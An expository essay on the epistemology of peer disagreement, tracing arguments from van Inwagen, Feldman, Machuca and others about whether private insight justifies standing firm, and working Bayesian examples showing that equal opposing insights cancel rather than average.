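# Private evidence on both sides of a disagreement between peers

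## What is private evidence, and why would it matter between equals?

The epistemology of disagreement is the study of what a person should believe on finding that an equally able and well-informed person disagrees. Private evidence is a ground for belief that a person cannot or does not share with others, such as an intuition or a practised eye. It seems to give people a reason to stand firm when argument has failed to settle a dispute. Philosophers mostly use examples from philosophy and restaurants to study the subject, but private evidence also comes up in the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, where people on both sides cite it.

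Much of the discussion goes back to a puzzle that the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen raised about himself in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, a paper he read at a colloquium in Chapel Hill in 1993. Van Inwagen is an incompatibilist, who holds that nobody has free will if the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. David Lewis, a philosopher whose ability he thought formidable, was a compatibilist and held that people could have free will even then. Lewis already knew and understood every argument that van Inwagen could offer, so van Inwagen asked how he could go on believing that Lewis was wrong. His "best guess" was that he had some philosophical insight that Lewis lacked. The insight would have to be incommunicable, because he had done all he could to communicate it, and Lewis had understood him perfectly and still disagreed.

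He was not much attached to the guess, but he felt sure that the question had some good answer. Otherwise he would have to become what he called a philosophical skeptic, a person who listens to every debate and never declares a winner, and he knew of no philosopher who lived like that.

Van Inwagen set out the problem in a later chapter for Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010). He supposed that one body of evidence cannot make it rational to accept a claim and also rational to accept its denial, and that he and Lewis had the same evidence about free will. If that evidence favours incompatibilism, Lewis was irrational to reject it. If it favours compatibilism, van Inwagen is irrational, and if it favours neither, both should have suspended judgment. In none of these cases are both of them rational. Yet van Inwagen was convinced that Lewis was rational and would not concede that he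 himself was irrational, so he had to give up one of the suppositions. He was tempted to give up the one about shared evidence.

That supposition looks secure only if all evidence is public, like the evidence used in courts and laboratories. In philosophy, public evidence consists of text and diagrams, and anyone who has read and understood an argument has it. Van Inwagen thought this view of evidence was too narrow. He gave the example that he sometimes knows his wife is angry when nobody else does, and cannot explain how he knows. It would be odd to conclude that he has no evidence.

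He then came close to rejecting the idea. He suggested that some accident of his brain's wiring might let him see that one proposition follows from another, even though his faculties in general are no better than Lewis's. But he disagrees with able philosophers about many things. If the same accident helps him every time, he seems to be claiming a superior mind, and if a different accident helps him each time, it is quite a coincidence that he has them all. In the end he admitted that he could neither accept the sceptical conclusion nor answer the argument for it.

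The Overcoming Bias blog post *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis* treats van Inwagen's stance as a clear case of bias and compares it with that of the philosopher Phillip Bricker, who rejects a different doctrine of Lewis's. Bricker grants that another person might have the same evidence, concepts and powers of reasoning, and concludes that the light of reason "shines on me and not on them". If anything, the comparison helps van Inwagen. An insight that Lewis lacked would at least explain why one of them got the answer right, whereas Bricker only asserts that he did. The post also relies on Lewis being cleverer, which van Inwagen never granted. A commenter pointed out that the two are equals by every outward measure, and that this makes the case interesting.

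### Peers, and the rules for disagreeing with them

Kelly's *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* defines epistemic peers on a question as people who are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Lackey's *What should we do when we disagree?* describes peers in much the same way, as equals in evidence and ability who have told each other all their reasons.

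Read strictly, these definitions remove van Inwagen's puzzle. If he has an insight that Lewis lacks, the two have different evidence and were never peers. King (2012), in *Disagreement: What's the Problem?*, argues that hardly anyone meets the standard anyway. He imagines a Peter and a David who read the same books, attend the same conferences and log their hours of thinking about freedom until the logs match, and he doubts that real philosophers often do this. That example assumes the narrow view that only arguments count as evidence. If intuitions count too, equal evidence is even rarer, because telling someone about an intuition does not give them that intuition.

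Adam Elga's definition allows peers to have different evidence. As Oppy explains in *Disagreement*, Elga has you count someone as a peer about a claim if you think that, should the two of you disagree, you are equally likely to be mistaken. Feldman and Warfield describe a weather forecaster whose rival is generally just as good, and who cannot tell which of them has extra information about this particular weekend. The rival is still a peer on Elga's definition. This definition is more useful for disputes in which people cite private grounds, so a peer here is someone you had reason, before the dispute, to think was about as likely as you to be right on the question.

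*Conciliationism* is the view that learning of a peer's disagreement requires you to move substantially towards the peer's view or suspend judgment. David Christensen introduced the standard example, a restaurant bill. In Oppy's version, two friends work out the shares in their heads, including a 15 per cent tip. One gets $63 a head and the other gets $61. They have done this many times and been right equally often, and neither has had more wine. Nearly everybody agrees that the one who got $63 should now be less sure of that answer.

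The *steadfast view* is that you may sometimes keep your belief unchanged when a peer disagrees. In Oppy's example, a colleague of ten years, apparently sincere and sane, remarks over coffee that 2+2 does not equal 4. Nearly everyone agrees that you should keep your belief and worry about the colleague. Kelly defends a bolder claim, that once you have thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments, a peer's strong disagreement does not by itself tend to make it less rational to keep your view. He had hard questions in mind, such as whether Truman decided to drop the atomic bomb partly to intimidate the Soviet Union. Oppy thinks the restaurant and coffee cases together refute both the rule that you must always change your belief when a peer disagrees and the rule that you never need to.

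Conciliationists usually rely on *Independence*, the principle that you may not discount a peer's opinion by using the reasoning in dispute. In a case from Oppy, two people at a racecourse watch a close finish, and one is sure that No. 4 won while the other is sure that No. 8 did. Under Independence, the first may not reason that No. 4 won, that his neighbour denies it, and that she must therefore have seen badly. He needs a separate reason to doubt her, such as a pillar that blocked her view. Feldman and Warfield say that inferring "she made a mistake" merely from "she disagrees" looks like overconfidence.

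*Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how good your evidence or reasoning is, rather than about the question itself. Chen and Worsnip, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, imagine a man who is confident that the Democrats will win an election. A friend then uses his past predictions to show him that he is prone to wishful thinking about politics. His record has no bearing on how anybody will vote, but it is a reason to doubt that his confidence was rational. A peer's disagreement works partly like this, since it suggests that you may have misjudged the evidence. Chen and Worsnip argue that it can also be ordinary evidence about the question.

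### Four kinds of private evidence

Most of the private evidence people cite falls into four kinds, and an argument that works against one kind may fail against another.

Van Inwagen had in mind insight or intuition that its owner cannot put into words. His best example is that mathematicians are often certain of a proposition before they can prove it. Since they often find the proof later, it seems likely that they had some sort of evidence all along. He also mentions Gödel, who as he understood it was convinced that the set of real numbers has size aleph-2. Nobody can settle that by looking for a proof, because the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. So later work tends to support some kinds of intuition, but there may be others that nobody will ever be able to check.

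Tacit skill comes from practice. The textbook example is the chicken sexer, who can tell male chicks from female ones without being able to explain how. Van Inwagen's reading of his wife's temper probably belongs here too. Unlike a single insight, a skill has a track record that other people can check. The chicken sexer has judged thousands of chicks, and a sceptic can count the mistakes without learning to see what the sexer sees.

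Personal information is what you know about your own present condition, such as being sober, rested and attentive, and do not know about the other person's. In the coffee example, you can tell that you are not drunk or delirious, but you can only guess about your colleague. If you say you slept well, your colleague has to take your word for it. Personal information is higher-order evidence, because being sober bears only on how far to trust your adding and not on what 2+2 comes to. Besong reports in *Disagreeing with Confidence* that personal information has a leading part in Lackey's theory of disagreement as a *symmetry-breaker*, a consideration that entitles one party to favour their own side although the two looked equal before.

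Some private evidence consists of facts that a person could share but withholds. In van Inwagen's chapter in Feldman and Warfield's volume, two people believe, on the same evidence, that a woman named Jane is honest, until one of them finds a well-hidden document proving that she has been defrauding her employers. The document is private evidence as long as a promise or a lawyer keeps the finder quiet, and it becomes public once the finder shares it.

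Forgotten evidence does not fit neatly into any of the four. Oppy, following Gilbert Harman, notes that people properly form a belief on good grounds and then discard the grounds, because memory is limited. Someone who worked through a literature twenty years ago and now remembers only the verdict has something that a newcomer lacks. Like someone with an insight, they cannot state it, but they once could have.

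### Why one-sided evidence would justify different beliefs

Jane's case shows the attraction most clearly. Before the discovery, both people are rational in thinking her honest. Afterwards, one is rational in thinking her a crook, and the other, who hasn't seen the new evidence, is still rational in thinking her honest. Even the uniqueness thesis, which holds that a given body of evidence justifies exactly one attitude to a claim, allows this result, because the two people no longer have the same evidence.

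The same holds when the evidence falls short of proof. Suppose the evidence two peers share leaves a claim at even odds, and one of them also has an intuition of a kind that is four times as likely to occur if the claim is true as if it is false. That figure is the intuition's *likelihood ratio*. It raises her odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80 per cent, while his probability stays at 50 per cent. Each is exactly as confident as their own evidence warrants. If she could share the intuition, he would also move to 80 per cent and the dispute would end. Because she can't, it continues, and she has a good reason not to move her confidence halfway towards his. Their standing as peers was an estimate of how often each tends to be right, and on this question she has extra evidence.

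Private evidence matters more when peers have no other way to settle their disagreement. Hilary Kornblith, in the Feldman and Warfield volume, observes that the diners can add up the bill again and will soon know who slipped, so a private conviction about the sum matters for a minute at most. Two philosophers who have argued about a question for twenty years have no comparable check, and no neutral third party to consult because third parties are divided too, so if private evidence counts in their dispute, it counts indefinitely.

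All of this depends on the evidence being genuine, and a strong feeling of having seen something is not enough. Van Inwagen imagines an objection from the ghost of W. K. Clifford, the Victorian mathematician who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. The ghost complains that a believer who lets an inner push settle a belief might as well toss a coin if the push does not track the truth. In the numerical example, such a push has a likelihood ratio of 1 because it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it should leave the odds unchanged.

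The other side must also lack the evidence, and here Jane's case differs from Lewis's. The person who found the document can know that the other has never seen it, whatever either of them thinks about Jane. Van Inwagen had no such way to tell that Lewis lacked his insight. He started from the conviction that he was right, or at any rate rational, and inferred the insight to explain why Lewis disagreed. Somebody with no opinion about free will would have no more reason to credit the insight to him than to Lewis. Independence rules out his inference for the same reason that it rules out the racegoer's, and Lewis could just as easily have drawn the same inference in his own favour.

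## How does a peer's matching claim remove the advantage?

Lewis could have claimed an insight of his own, and the standard objection to private evidence starts from that possibility. A *matching claim* is a peer's claim to have private evidence for the opposite view, and the objection is that a matching claim takes away whatever advantage private evidence would otherwise give. If p is the proposition in dispute, for instance that nobody could have free will in a deterministic world, the argument is:

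1. I have private evidence for p.
2. My peer has an equally credible claim to private evidence against p.
3. I have no independent reason to think that mine is better.
4. Evidence that my peer has such evidence counts against p as much as mine counts for it.
5. So my private evidence gives me no advantage.

An objector who argues like this can accept that private evidence is real, and that it would justify a person's belief if nobody else had any. The person loses the advantage only after learning that the peer also claims to have private evidence.

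### From van Inwagen's question to Feldman's answer

Van Inwagen noticed the symmetry himself but used it differently. He thought his guess about Lewis also applied to politics. He imagined people who think the Syndicalist Party is the last hope of a country called Ruritania, and who know that learned and honest people think a Syndicalist government would ruin it. The party's supporters can answer every rebuttal, but their opponents can answer them back, and so on without end. He was inclined to say that his own political beliefs, too, rested on some insight the other side lacked.

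He then discussed religious belief. He thought that Clifford's rule against believing on insufficient evidence was really aimed at religion, and that the people who applied it there did not apply it to their own philosophical and political beliefs. In a passage that Overcoming Bias quotes, he asked anyone who accepts incommunicable insight as evidence whether they had any particular reason to deny that some religious believers have such insight too. A believer's insight might support her faith just as a philosopher's insight supports his disagreement with Quine or Kripke.

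This is a good defence of religious believers, but it is also a concession, because anyone who counts incommunicable insight as evidence has no obvious way to reserve it for their own side. Van Inwagen's question puts believers and philosophers in the same position, but leaves open whether that position is defensible once two people with opposite insights meet.

Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007), argued that it is not. He had co-taught a religion course to undergraduates with very different views, most of whom were content to agree to disagree, and he wanted to know whether that attitude makes sense. He asked whether two peers who have told each other their evidence can both be reasonable, and whether each can think that the other is. It is easy to see how both could be reasonable while one has evidence that the other hasn't heard about, as in Jane's case, but hard to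 see how they could be once they have shared it.

Private evidence might seem to stop people from ever reaching that point, since they always have some evidence they cannot share. Feldman allows that a theist may have had religious experiences, or may just have a strong sense that the familiar arguments, taken together, favour her side. An atheist may have an equally strong sense that the arguments don't. Feldman also quotes the philosopher Gideon Rosen, who held that if cruelty still strikes him as self-evidently wrong after he has reflected on the outlook of people who prize it, he has a powerful ground for thinking it wrong, even though people who lack that ground may be justified in disagreeing.

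Feldman replies by comparing insight with eyesight. Two people look out of a window at a college quad. Each knows that the other is honest, and they think their eyesight is about equally good. One seems to see the dean standing in the quad, where he often is, and the other seems to see nobody there. Each can reasonably trust their own eyes until they compare notes, but Feldman thinks that both should then suspend judgment. Either the first is seeing things or the second is missing something, and neither knows which. The first can't settle it by insisting that she seems to see the dean, because she would also seem to see him if she were seeing things.

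Feldman thinks the same of the theist and the atheist. Each knows that the other has an insight with some force as evidence. Feldman relies on the principle that "evidence of evidence is evidence", or more carefully, that evidence that there is evidence for p is itself evidence for p. On this principle, a theist who learns of the atheist's insight gains some evidence against the existence of God, although she cannot have the insight herself.

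Feldman gives a parallel case with ordinary evidence. One detective has a good case against a suspect named Lefty, another has an equally good case against Righty, and only one of the suspects can be guilty. Suppose each detective learns about the other's case and has no reason to think it weaker. If the first still believes that Lefty did it, she is favouring a body of evidence because she had it first, which Feldman calls a failure to treat like cases alike.

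*Reasonable Disagreement*, a later post on the Overcoming Bias blog, defends van Inwagen's more generous result, that he and Lewis are both reasonable. It argues that philosophers' beliefs rest partly on states that are either incommunicable insights or errors that their owners cannot tell apart from insights. Nothing the two men said to each other led either to discover such an error, so each may go on trusting his own state. But conversation would not expose an incommunicable error. Their talks would have gone the same way whichever of them was mistaken, so the talks give neither man a reason to trust himself.

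### Where the premises can fail

Objectors usually grant premise 1, that I have private evidence for p, but they could be stricter about it. Feldman mentions two kinds of private evidence, and only one of them, religious experience, is clearly additional to the arguments. The other, a theist's strong sense that the arguments favour her side, may be no more than her verdict on them. If so, she counts the arguments twice when she treats that sense as further evidence. Whitaker (2020), whose dissertation *The Epistemology of Disagreement* defends private evidence, makes the related point that whatever a person cannot communicate may already be part of the total evidence on which she formed her belief. If so, she gains nothing extra by discovering that she can't communicate it.

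Premise 2, that my peer has an equally credible claim to private evidence against p, is false of some opponents. Feldman does not think an astrologer's conviction gives anyone a reason to suspend judgment about astrology. He says much the same about Rosen's admirer of cruelty, whose other beliefs would probably turn out to be odd too. A peer may also have misjudged the public arguments and have no private evidence to match my insight.

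The dean case is less like a clash of insights than it looks, because one person seems to see the dean and the other just fails to see him. That failure is good evidence that the dean is absent only because anyone with normal eyesight would notice a man standing in the middle of the quad. An insight need not be available to everyone in this way. If an accident of van Inwagen's brain let him see that free will and determinism are incompatible, nobody would expect Lewis to see it too, so Lewis's failure to see it would be weak evidence that they are compatible. Feldman's comparison is therefore most convincing when the peer has a positive insight of his own. If the peer merely lacks my insight, how strongly this counts against it depends largely on whether he would have had it if it were genuine.

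Premise 3 is that I have no independent reason to think my evidence is better. An independent reason is one that does not rest on p or on my reasoning for p. Feldman considers people who think they have such a reason, for example theists who say that atheists are blind to religious truth, or atheists who say that a psychological need blinds theists. He answers that these claims need evidence like any others. People who have that evidence can present it, and then either everyone will agree about who the better judge is or nobody will have a basis for saying. To defend his own atheism, Feldman would have to be justified in explaining religious belief away, and he admits that he can't do so with any confidence.

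This answer has a gap because Feldman assumes that anyone with a reason to trust their own insight can state that reason, which a defender of private evidence denies. The theist might have an incommunicable sense that her insight is the sound one. But that sense is also private evidence, and the atheist can match it with a similar sense about his own insight. If she appeals to a further feeling, he can too. A private reason for preferring my private evidence therefore helps only if my peer can't make a similar claim. Otherwise we have to break the tie with something we can both inspect, such as a chicken sexer's record.

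Whitaker discusses an example of Christensen's in which two friends have watches of comparable quality, and one day the watches differ by about ten minutes. Neither friend should trust his own watch more just because it is his. Whitaker objects that people can compare watches from a neutral position, whereas nobody can step outside their own point of view to compare two insights. He is right about the difference, but it doesn't help the owner of an insight much, because if I can't compare my insight with yours, I can't have found that mine is better.

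Premise 4 combines the claim that a peer's having evidence against p is itself evidence against p with the claim that this evidence weighs as much as my own evidence for p.

Biro and Lampert, in *"Peer Disagreement" and Evidence of Evidence*, reject Feldman's principle that evidence of evidence is evidence. They think a disagreement may give me a reason to re-examine my evidence, but that this is different from having evidence against my belief. The principle would make what I should believe about p depend partly on what somebody else believes, even if I did not know why he believed it, and they find that dependence suspect. They also define peers so strictly that peers never disagree, so every real dispute is between people who are only roughly equal.

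Their alternative does little for someone with an insight. She can check an argument for a faulty step, but there is not much to check in an insight. If she consults it again, she will presumably have it again, and her peer will have his. So if disagreement calls only for a second look, both will soon return to their original views. The point about strict peers also doesn't undermine the numbered argument, which needs only peers in Elga's looser sense.

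The writer of *Reasonable Disagreement* also attacks this principle in a comment beneath the post. Lewis and van Inwagen disagreed about how objects persist through time, and their reasons came from other doctrines, such as what it takes for a property to be intrinsic to a thing. Putting "and Lewis disagrees" into van Inwagen's argument adds nothing to it, so the disagreement is an "idle cog". That is true of the argument, but things other than arguments can make a belief reasonable. A thermometer reading doesn't explain why a room is hot, but it is still a good reason to think the room is hot. Van Inwagen's insight is also not a step in any argument he could give. If Lewis's insight is an idle cog, then so is van Inwagen's, and van Inwagen is worse off than Feldman would leave him.

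Whitaker accepts Feldman's principle for the sake of argument, but objects that the phrase "if things are on a par" assumes without argument that the two sides' evidence has equal weight. A detective could read her colleague's file and find that his case was as good as hers, but she can't inspect his private evidence. She learns only that he has enough to convince him. She has no reason to think his evidence inferior, superior or equal to her own, and Whitaker concludes that people are usually justified in keeping their own view when they first discover a disagreement.

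If all she knows about her peer's insight is that it convinced someone she had reason to think as reliable as herself, she has to judge the insight by her estimate of him. To rank it below her own, she would need to know something against it, and her ignorance of the insight isn't enough. Whitaker may still be right that having an insight gives a person more than hearing a report of one, and whether equal insights cancel exactly is a separate question.

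The four premises do not imply that the two peers should suspend judgment. If the private evidence on both sides no longer counts, the public evidence still does, and where it clearly favours p, both peers should believe p. Feldman recommends suspending judgment because he thinks that in the serious disputes our evidence is "decidedly modest to begin with".

### When my rival uses my own strategy

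Feldman's argument concerns the evidence for and against p. Diego Machuca, a philosopher with sceptical sympathies, sets out an argument about how people settle disputes in their own minds in *Personal Information as Symmetry Breaker in Disagreements* (2021) and again in his book *Disagreement* (2024).

In the book he argues against a strategy that the philosopher David Enoch defends. Enoch holds that when a peer denies p, I may sometimes conclude that he is less reliable on the subject than I thought, because he believes something false and not because he disagrees with me. Enoch thinks this answers the worry about symmetry. My peer's opinion and mine may look alike from outside, but I believe p and not its denial, so I have a reason to think him less reliable and no corresponding reason to think myself less reliable.

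Machuca objects that this begs the question, because the two people are arguing about whether p is true. He adds that my rival can go through the same steps starting from the denial of p, and that I know this. Since I believe p, I must think my rival reaches a falsehood by trusting himself, which is the same strategy I am using. So my own beliefs already give me one example of the strategy failing, and Machuca asks what is so special about me that it could not fail in my case too.

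The 2021 article applies this argument to people who rely on knowledge of their own condition, but it fits private evidence of any kind. Suppose two peers disagree about whether p is true, and each follows the rule "keep your view if your private evidence supports it". Exactly one of them is right. The same is true of every such pair, so people who follow the rule in these disputes are right half the time. Someone who knows nothing about her case except that she is following the rule should expect no better.

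Half is an average, and some people who follow the rule may do much better than others. But a person needs a reason to think that her insight is better than her peer's before she can place herself above the average. The argument therefore depends on premise 3 as much as Feldman's does, and it is no objection to a person who has an independent reason to trust herself.

This argument does not depend on premise 4, so it is harder to escape. Elsewhere in the book, Machuca distinguishes a rebutting defeater, a reason to think that p is false, from an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt the connection between p and one's evidence for it. Feldman treats the peer's insight as a reason to think that p is false. A rival who uses my strategy and gets the opposite result instead gives me a reason to doubt that the strategy connects my belief with the truth. Even if Biro and Lampert are right that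 evidence of evidence is not evidence, I would still have to worry about my method.

### Failing to persuade and losing justification

The conclusion that my private evidence gives me no advantage can be weak or strong. The weak conclusion is that I cannot use the evidence to persuade my peer or an onlooker. The strong conclusion is that I should lower my own confidence.

The weak conclusion is close to trivial, because I can't share my private evidence and an onlooker who hears two people claim opposite insights has no basis for choosing between them. The strong conclusion does not follow from it. Machuca describes a case from the philosopher Ernest Sosa in which an employee asks to leave work early because of a headache and the boss says the headache is fake. The employee may be unable to prove anything to the boss or anyone else in the office, but still seems to have no reason to doubt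 that the headache is real.

Van Inwagen's example of Jane can be extended to show what the strong conclusion depends on. Suppose the person who found the document proving Jane's fraud has promised not to show it to anyone, and a colleague then says he has a secret document that clears Jane. An onlooker who knows neither of them cannot decide whom to believe. If the finder knows that her colleague often makes things up, she can ignore his claim, and her failure to convince the onlooker is not evidence about Jane. If she knows he is as honest and careful as she is, she should become less confident, because a document clearing Jane probably exists. She would have the same reason to be less confident if there were no onlooker to convince.

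Machuca anticipates that critics may accuse him of confusing the two conclusions. The accusation arises over an example of Lackey's, in which two roommates disagree about whether a friend is sitting at their dining table, and one of them is hallucinating because somebody drugged him without his knowledge. Lackey grants that the drugged roommate is as reasonable as the other from his own point of view, but says that their beliefs are not equally justified, because one comes from seeing and the other from a hallucination. Machuca replies that the sober roommate needs reasons, to give to herself as well as to him, for thinking that she isn't the one who was drugged. A critic will say that being justified is different from being able to show it. Machuca answers that some disagreements challenge a person to search for and articulate the actual reasons for her belief, mainly for her own sake, to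 find out whether it rests on good grounds or on some distorting influence.

This answer doesn't succeed as it stands. It shows that searching for reasons has a point even when nobody else is listening, but not that a person who finds none she can state has lost her justification. A chicken sexer who looks for the reasons behind his verdicts won't find any he can state, yet his verdicts are well founded. If justification required reasons that a person could state, private evidence would never have justified anybody, with or without a peer, and the objection to it would be unnecessary.

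Machuca's own remarks suggest a better answer. Lackey's reply is externalist, meaning that it takes the reliability of the process behind a belief to help justify the belief, even if the believer can't tell that the process is reliable. Machuca points out that some externalists think a person loses her justification if she has a reason to doubt her belief and nothing to answer the doubt. Disagreement with someone she had no grounds to think deficient gives her such a reason. He adds that she can remove it only by offering compelling reasons to think she judged the evidence correctly, but his argument would still work if she only needed something that answers the doubt, such as a good record or the knowledge that her colleague invents documents. The chicken sexer can ordinarily meet this weaker requirement, but not when a second sexer with an equally good record examines the same chick and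 gives the opposite verdict. On this version, the strong conclusion holds whenever premises 2 and 3 do, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone can be persuaded.

Kelly has a reply that still works after this repair. Machuca reports that Kelly, writing about bias, argued that two people may accuse each other of bias with equal conviction without being equally biased or equally good at spotting bias. If one of them judges the issues more accurately, the two are not in the same position. Machuca answers that we have no principled way to tell which of them that is. His answer does not refute Kelly's claim, because Kelly's claim is about how reliable the two people are and premise 3 is about what each of them has reason to believe. Kelly and Machuca disagree about whether an advantage that a person cannot detect can still justify her. If it can, van Inwagen may have been justified in rejecting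 Lewis's view all along, though he could not have told that the insight was his and not Lewis's.

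## Do equal and opposite private claims cancel exactly?

Two insights cancel exactly only if they are equally strong, as measured by their likelihood ratios. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 per cent corresponds to odds of 1:4. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1/4 counts against p as strongly as a ratio of 4 counts in its favour.

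Suppose two peers, Ruth and Sam, agree that the public evidence gives p a probability of 20 per cent. Ruth has an insight in favour of p with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises her odds from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50 per cent. Sam has an equally strong insight against p, which lowers his odds to 1:16, or 5.9 per cent. Neither can explain their insight to the other, but each can state a probability.

Ruth knows that Sam's odds started at 1:4 and are now 1:16, so his insight, whatever it is, must have a likelihood ratio of 1/4. She multiplies her own odds of 1:1 by that ratio and returns to 1:4. Sam reasons in the same way, multiplies his odds by 4 and also returns to 1:4, or 20 per cent.

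Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, has a model in which this inference is beyond dispute. Carmen draws a marble from an urn of 25 white and 25 black marbles, marks it with invisible ink and puts it in a jar with nine others from the urn. Ivy counts the white marbles in the jar and reports how probable she thinks it is that the marked one is white. Carmen then swaps the nine unmarked marbles for a fresh random nine and shows the jar to Zack, who also reports. Player sees neither jar, but a report of 70 per cent tells him that the jar held seven white marbles. If the proportion of white marbles in the urn is r, and the two reports are y and z, Player's probability should be

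$$\frac{yz(1-r)}{yz(1-r)+(1-y)(1-z)r}$$

With r at 20 per cent, y at 50 per cent and z at 5.9 per cent, the formula gives 20 per cent, as it did for Ruth and Sam. It multiplies the two people's odds and divides once by the odds they started from, because both opinions already include the starting point. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) point out in *Every pooling rule has its world* that plain multiplication counts a shared starting point twice. Here, plain multiplication would take Ruth down to Sam's 5.9 per cent.

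Tammet and his co-authors list three conditions for the corrected rule. Both reports must be well calibrated, meaning that things a person calls 80 per cent likely happen 80 per cent of the time. Both people must start from the same probability. And their evidence must be conditionally independent, so once you know whether p is true, you learn nothing more about one person's evidence from the other's. When all three conditions hold, hearing that Sam has an insight of a given strength should change Ruth's probability exactly as much as having the insight herself would.

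So cancellation takes both people back to what the public evidence supports, which may be far from suspended judgment. Before they spoke, Ruth was undecided about p, and afterwards she should think it probably false. If p had been 95 per cent likely on the public evidence, Ruth's insight would have raised her confidence to 98.7 per cent, Sam's would have lowered his to 82.6 per cent, and both should have returned to 95 per cent after speaking.

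### Why cancelling is not averaging

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, argue that giving peers equal weight requires only that it make no difference which opinion belongs to whom. Multiplying odds meets that requirement as well as averaging does, so on this account Ruth and Sam can give each other equal weight without meeting halfway, at 27.9 per cent. Some conciliationists have written as if equal weight meant meeting halfway. Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, cites Christensen's advice that peers should come close to splitting the difference, but defends equal weight without taking a stand on that rule.

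Averaging goes wrong here because it ignores the probability the two people started from. Ruth's insight raised her probability by 30 points and Sam's lowered his by only 14, although the insights are equally strong. A given likelihood ratio moves a probability by fewer points as the probability gets closer to 0 or 100 per cent. The average therefore comes out above 20 per cent, as if Ruth had the better evidence.

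Logarithms make the balance easier to see, because they turn multiplication into addition. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats the logarithm of the odds as a unit for the strength of evidence, so that a person's opinion is a starting point plus the evidence received. In base 2, Ruth and Sam both start at −2. Ruth's insight adds 2 and Sam's subtracts 2, so the total is −2 again. The same work discusses whether to add different people's evidence or average it. The choice makes no difference for exactly opposed insights, since the sum and the average are both zero, but it matters when the insights point the same way. If Ruth and Sam both had a ratio of 4 in favour of p, adding their evidence would multiply the odds by 16, while averaging it would multiply them by only 4.

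The fault in averaging tends not to show in the standard examples of peer disagreement, because nothing favours either side at the start. If the public evidence had made p 50 per cent likely, Ruth would have reached 80 per cent and Sam 20, and both methods would have given 50.

Averaging also fails when peers agree. Easwaran and colleagues borrow a case from Christensen in which a doctor is 97 per cent confident of a drug dosage and an equally qualified colleague, working separately, is 96 per cent confident of the same dosage. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence, but it should plainly rise. Bradley (2017), in *Learning from others*, finds that averaging is compatible with Bayesian updating only in trivial circumstances. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, report a related result. If someone would adopt either of two experts' opinions on hearing it alone,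 and plans to average them if they differ, then to be consistent they must be certain that the experts will never differ.

Averaging is right for a different kind of problem, such as a claim with two possible meanings. In an example from Tammet and his co-authors, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30 per cent chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and 80 per cent if the speaker means the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55 per cent chance of being true.

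Perhaps only one of Ruth and Sam has a real insight, and the other has a feeling no better than a coin flip. If the real insight is Ruth's, p has a probability of 50 per cent, and if it is Sam's, 5.9 per cent. A simple average of the two would be wrong, because the reports are evidence about whose insight is real. A ratio of 4 corresponds to an insight that is right 80 per cent of the time. Since p had an initial probability of 20 per cent, such an insight would favour p 32 per cent of the time and count against it 68 per cent of the time. A coin flip would go either way equally often, so Sam, who came out against p, is about twice as likely as Ruth to have the real insight. Weighting 50 per cent by 0.32 and 5.9 per cent by 0.68 gives 20 per cent again.

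### When a claim may be hollow

So far Ruth has taken Sam's word that he has an insight of a certain strength, but people sometimes report insights they do not have. Easwaran and colleagues note that a person's degree of belief in a claim is not, in general, the same as their reliability when they testify to it. Sam's being 80 per cent sure gives Ruth a ratio of 4 only if he is right 80 per cent of the time when he is that sure.

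Now suppose that the public evidence leaves p at 50 per cent, and that real private evidence is right 80 per cent of the time. When somebody claims to have private evidence, the probability that it is real is 0.75. Otherwise they have no evidence, and their claim is equally likely to favour either side. If p is false, the probability that Sam will claim to have evidence against it is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725. If p is true, the probability is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.275. His claim therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 against p, compared with 4 for real evidence.

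If Ruth treats her own insight as certainly real and discounts only Sam's, her odds are 4 divided by 2.6, or about 1.5:1, and she stays at 60 per cent. The more she doubts him, the less she has to move:

| Chance that Sam's claim is real | Likelihood ratio of his claim against p | Ruth's probability if she discounts only Sam |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 50% |
| 75% | 2.6 | 60% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 68% |
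| 25% | 1.4 | 75% |
| 0% | 1.0 | 80% |

If Ruth discounts her own claim at the same rate, the ratios match again and she returns to 50 per cent, whatever the rate is. On this view she was also too confident before she met Sam, because her insight justified only 72.5 per cent, not 80. The general unreliability of insights therefore gives her no reason to favour her own side. She would need a reason to discount Sam's claim that doesn't apply to hers.

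The dispute is over whether she may apply such a one-sided discount. In the example, the discount amounts to thinking that she is right 80 per cent of the time and Sam 72.5 per cent. But then she does not think the two of them are equally likely to be mistaken when they disagree, so Sam was never her peer in Elga's sense. If she did count him as a peer beforehand, Independence requires her to have a separate reason to doubt him. Arithmetic cannot settle whether having an insight first-hand could be such a reason.

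An argument of Elga's shows that someone who routinely applies the discount will become very confident of having the better record. In Justin's retelling, in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, two copy-editors count the mistakes in the same long series of articles and compare their counts, with no way to find out the correct numbers. If one of them is 70 per cent confident of being right whenever they disagree, by the end she will be extremely confident that she has the better record. Ruth's 60 per cent has the same effect more slowly. After a hundred separate yes-or-no disputes with Sam, she would expect to have been right in about sixty, and she would be roughly 98 per cent sure that she had been right more often than he had. That conclusion could be true, if a quarter of Sam's claims are hollow and none of hers are, but her disagreements with him would have given her no evidence of it.

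### Shared sources and different starting points

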